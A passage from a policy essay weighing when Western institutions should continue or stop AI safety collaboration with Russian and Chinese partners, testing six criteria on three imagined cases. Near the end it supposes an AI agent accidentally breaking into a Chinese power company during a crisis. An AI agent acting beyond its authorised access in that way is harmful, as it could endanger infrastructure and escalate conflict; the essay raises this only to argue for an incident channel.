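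The opposing concern is that a partner can call almost any project safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make the model both safer and more useful. Partners could therefore truthfully describe a joint project to improve the method as safety research, even if it also helped a rival build a better product. Similarly, JINR's charter limits its research to peaceful purposes, but the institute has helped train engineers for missile makers.

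Governments also bring other aims to safety talks, as the American delegation found in Geneva. Each side suspects the other. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the paper in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

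The Chinese text also calls on governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before the dialogue, which safety talks should not require. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and Xi still met three days later. If a government had to suspend its sanctions for safety talks to continue, a rival could use the talks to protect itself from the consequences of its actions.

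A shared danger is a good reason to talk to whoever controls part of it, but only about that part. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, talked to Rosatom about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. An organiser who cites safety as a reason to engage should be able to name the danger and explain what this partner can do about it that others cannot.

### Six possible tests

The experience of 2022 suggests several tests for deciding when to stop. None of the bodies that broke with Russia designed them for AI.

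The easiest test to apply is whether the state has committed a grave new act, because everyone can see when an invasion begins. The CERN Council took its first measures within two weeks of the invasion, without investigating any individual institutes. Contact over Zaporizhzhia counts against using this test alone, since the seizure of the plant made it necessary to talk to Rosatom. Organisers would also have to decide which acts are grave enough. Russia's annexation of Crimea did not stop CERN from giving JINR observer status a few months later. A Chinese university could apply the same test to American partners if the United States started a war, and organisers who want the test to look fair would have to accept that.

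Organisers could instead judge the institution's own part in the act, as the European University Association did when it suspended universities over the rectors' statement. But it is difficult to find out what an institution does. Someone organising a two-day workshop has neither the time nor the sources to investigate a Chinese university as Tetiana Hryn'ova investigated JINR. Even her years of work left important questions open.

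A legal listing spares the organisers that work, and they must obey it anyway. It is also quick to check, as the case of the Czech papers showed. But the absence of a listing proves little, because governments can be slow to act, as the United States was with Skoltech.

Judging an exchange by its content is more precise, because organisers can drop a dangerous topic and keep the rest. The ITER agreement lets members withhold technology covered by their export controls without expelling Russia. But an exchange on a harmless subject can lend prestige to the wrong partner, as ITER's new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute shows.

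Cutting an institutional tie does less harm when people can stay in touch privately. Theoretical physicists lost less than experimental physicists after 2022 because they could still work together by video call. Most AI safety talks could survive a break between institutions in the same way, but joint testing of an unreleased model could not.

Finally, an institution could make it a rule to stop only if it also states what would have to change before it resumes. The Czech Academy of Sciences stated such a condition, but the German organisations did not. Russia has not met the Czech condition, which was to end its aggression, so the practical result so far is the same as in Germany. Stating a condition makes a break easier to end but does not show whether the break was justified.

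Applied to three imaginary cases, the tests give different results:

| Test | Moscow researcher at a closed workshop | Statement with a restricted Chinese university | Same statement after an attack on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave new act by the state | Stop | Continue | Stop |
| The institution's own part | Stop | Depends on why it is restricted | The same, unless it supports the attack |
| Legal listing | Probably stop | Probably continue | Continue until new sanctions forbid it |
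| Content of the exchange | Depends on the topic | Continue | Continue |
| Private contact available | Yes, but risky | Yes | Yes, but risky |
| Conditions for resuming | State them | Not needed yet | State them at once |

### A researcher from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology

Suppose organisers in Paris want to invite a researcher from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) to a closed workshop on AI safety. The researcher studies how to make neural networks more reliable and has never worked on weapons.

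The tests based on the state and the institution both count against the invitation. Russia is still waging its war, and MIPT has a large state grant for projects combining drones with AI. The grant makes the invitation harder to excuse than one involving, say, a particle physicist at the same institute, because research on reliable neural networks could help a drone recognise its target.

Inviting the MIPT researcher may be lawful, because sanctions on the institute do not automatically apply to its employees. But if European participants explained an unpublished method to the researcher, they might breach the EU's ban on technical assistance, even if MIPT received no money. American participants would also have to check US Treasury sanctions. The organisers would need a lawyer's advice on all of these questions.

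The content test could lead to the opposite conclusion. A rival would learn very little from a discussion of how to define an AI incident, and Bucknall and colleagues rate such work as low-risk. It would learn much more from a session on getting a model to reveal its hacking abilities. Because the workshop is closed so that people can say things they would not publish, the organisers would find it hard to guarantee that the conversation stayed on defining incidents.

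The organisers might invite the researcher as a private individual. That would respect the difference between a person and an institute but change little in practice. Under Russia's vetting rules for foreign trips, the researcher would probably still need the employer's approval, and security officials could demand a report afterwards. A refusal might put the researcher in danger, which the organisers should consider before sending the invitation.

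On balance, the organisers should not invite the researcher to this workshop. The argument from shared danger would support inviting the researcher only if MIPT controlled a danger that the participants wanted to discuss. It might if the subject were the use of AI in drones, but then the participants would need someone who could speak for the people deploying the drones, and a junior researcher on neural networks could not. Where the law permits, Western scientists could still discuss the researcher's published papers or invite a Russian colleague who has moved abroad.

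### A statement with a Chinese university

In the second case, a Western university plans a public statement on AI safety with a Chinese university to which the US government restricts exports. The statement calls on companies to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

Chinese and Western researchers have already issued joint statements. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge issued one in 2025 when they launched a research network, according to AIR Net (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* describes another, whose signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

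A short public text passes on almost no technical knowledge. Export restrictions limit what an American university may send to its Chinese partner, such as advanced chips or controlled software, but they presumably don't cover a call for more testing. Drafting it could still cause problems if one side explained how it tests its own models, so the participants should agree beforehand to use only published methods.

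The strongest objection to engagement concerns who the partner is. MIPT was already under US export restrictions when Russia invaded. A university that had signed a safety statement with it two months before the invasion would have broken no obvious rule, but would soon have regretted giving MIPT the publicity. An export restriction is therefore a reason to find out what the government accuses the institution of doing. A Chinese university restricted for helping to design weapons is a worse partner than one restricted for once buying a controlled instrument without a licence.

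Whether a joint public call for AI safety testing is acceptable can depend on whether the partner is judged by the content of the collaboration or by its institutional role. A university that designs weapons would be acceptable under the first test, because the statement would not help it build them, but unacceptable under the second. The second test is more convincing for a ceremony with both universities' logos, because the partner mainly gains prestige. It is less convincing for a text signed by individual scientists.

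Scientists from both universities could therefore sign the statement personally, without their universities signing it, as they do at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS lists signatories with their employers, so the university would still gain some prestige. The LHC experiments dealt with a similar problem by leaving the names of Russian institutes off their papers. Leaving out employers would weaken a political statement more than a physics paper, because readers want to know that scientists with access to Chinese officials agree with it. Naming the employer seems acceptable if the restriction concerns a minor export violation, but if it concerns weapons, the scientists should leave the name out or find other partners.

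### The same statement after an attack on Taiwan

Suppose China attacks Taiwan a week before the statement is due to appear. Taiwan was already a source of tension when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry said Xi had told Trump that the United States must handle the issue properly to avoid serious turbulence in US-China relations, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

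The attack does not change the text of the statement or what the university did before it. Anyone who judges the exchange only by its content, or only by the university's earlier record, therefore has no reason to stop. New sanctions might take months to arrive. Someone who applies the test of a grave new act would withdraw immediately.

In this case the gravity of the attack should rule out a joint statement, because no wording would be both honest and safe for the Chinese scientists to sign. If the scientists said nothing about the attack, they would appear to treat it as irrelevant to the world's safety, but if they condemned it, the Chinese signatories could face punishment at home.

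Chinese university leaders might also quickly come under pressure to endorse the attack, as Russian rectors did in 2022. An endorsement would give the Western university a second reason to withdraw.

Withdrawing from the statement should not mean ending every contact. Following the example of the US National Academy of Sciences in 1980, a university could cancel public events while its researchers kept talking privately about accidental cyberattacks, provided the Chinese participants wanted to continue and could do so safely. The university should also consult Taiwanese scientists, who would have the same claim to be heard as Ukrainian scientists had in 2022, though they could reasonably disagree with one another about private talks.

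The incident channel would matter more than before, because both armed forces would be looking for signs of an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might assume that the United States had entered the war. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

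A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate cyberattack as an AI agent's mistake. This is the most serious worry about the safety label, because believing a false alert could leave a country undefended. But American officials could ask for technical evidence and keep their defences in place while they checked it. Closing the channel would cut off true warnings as well as false ones.
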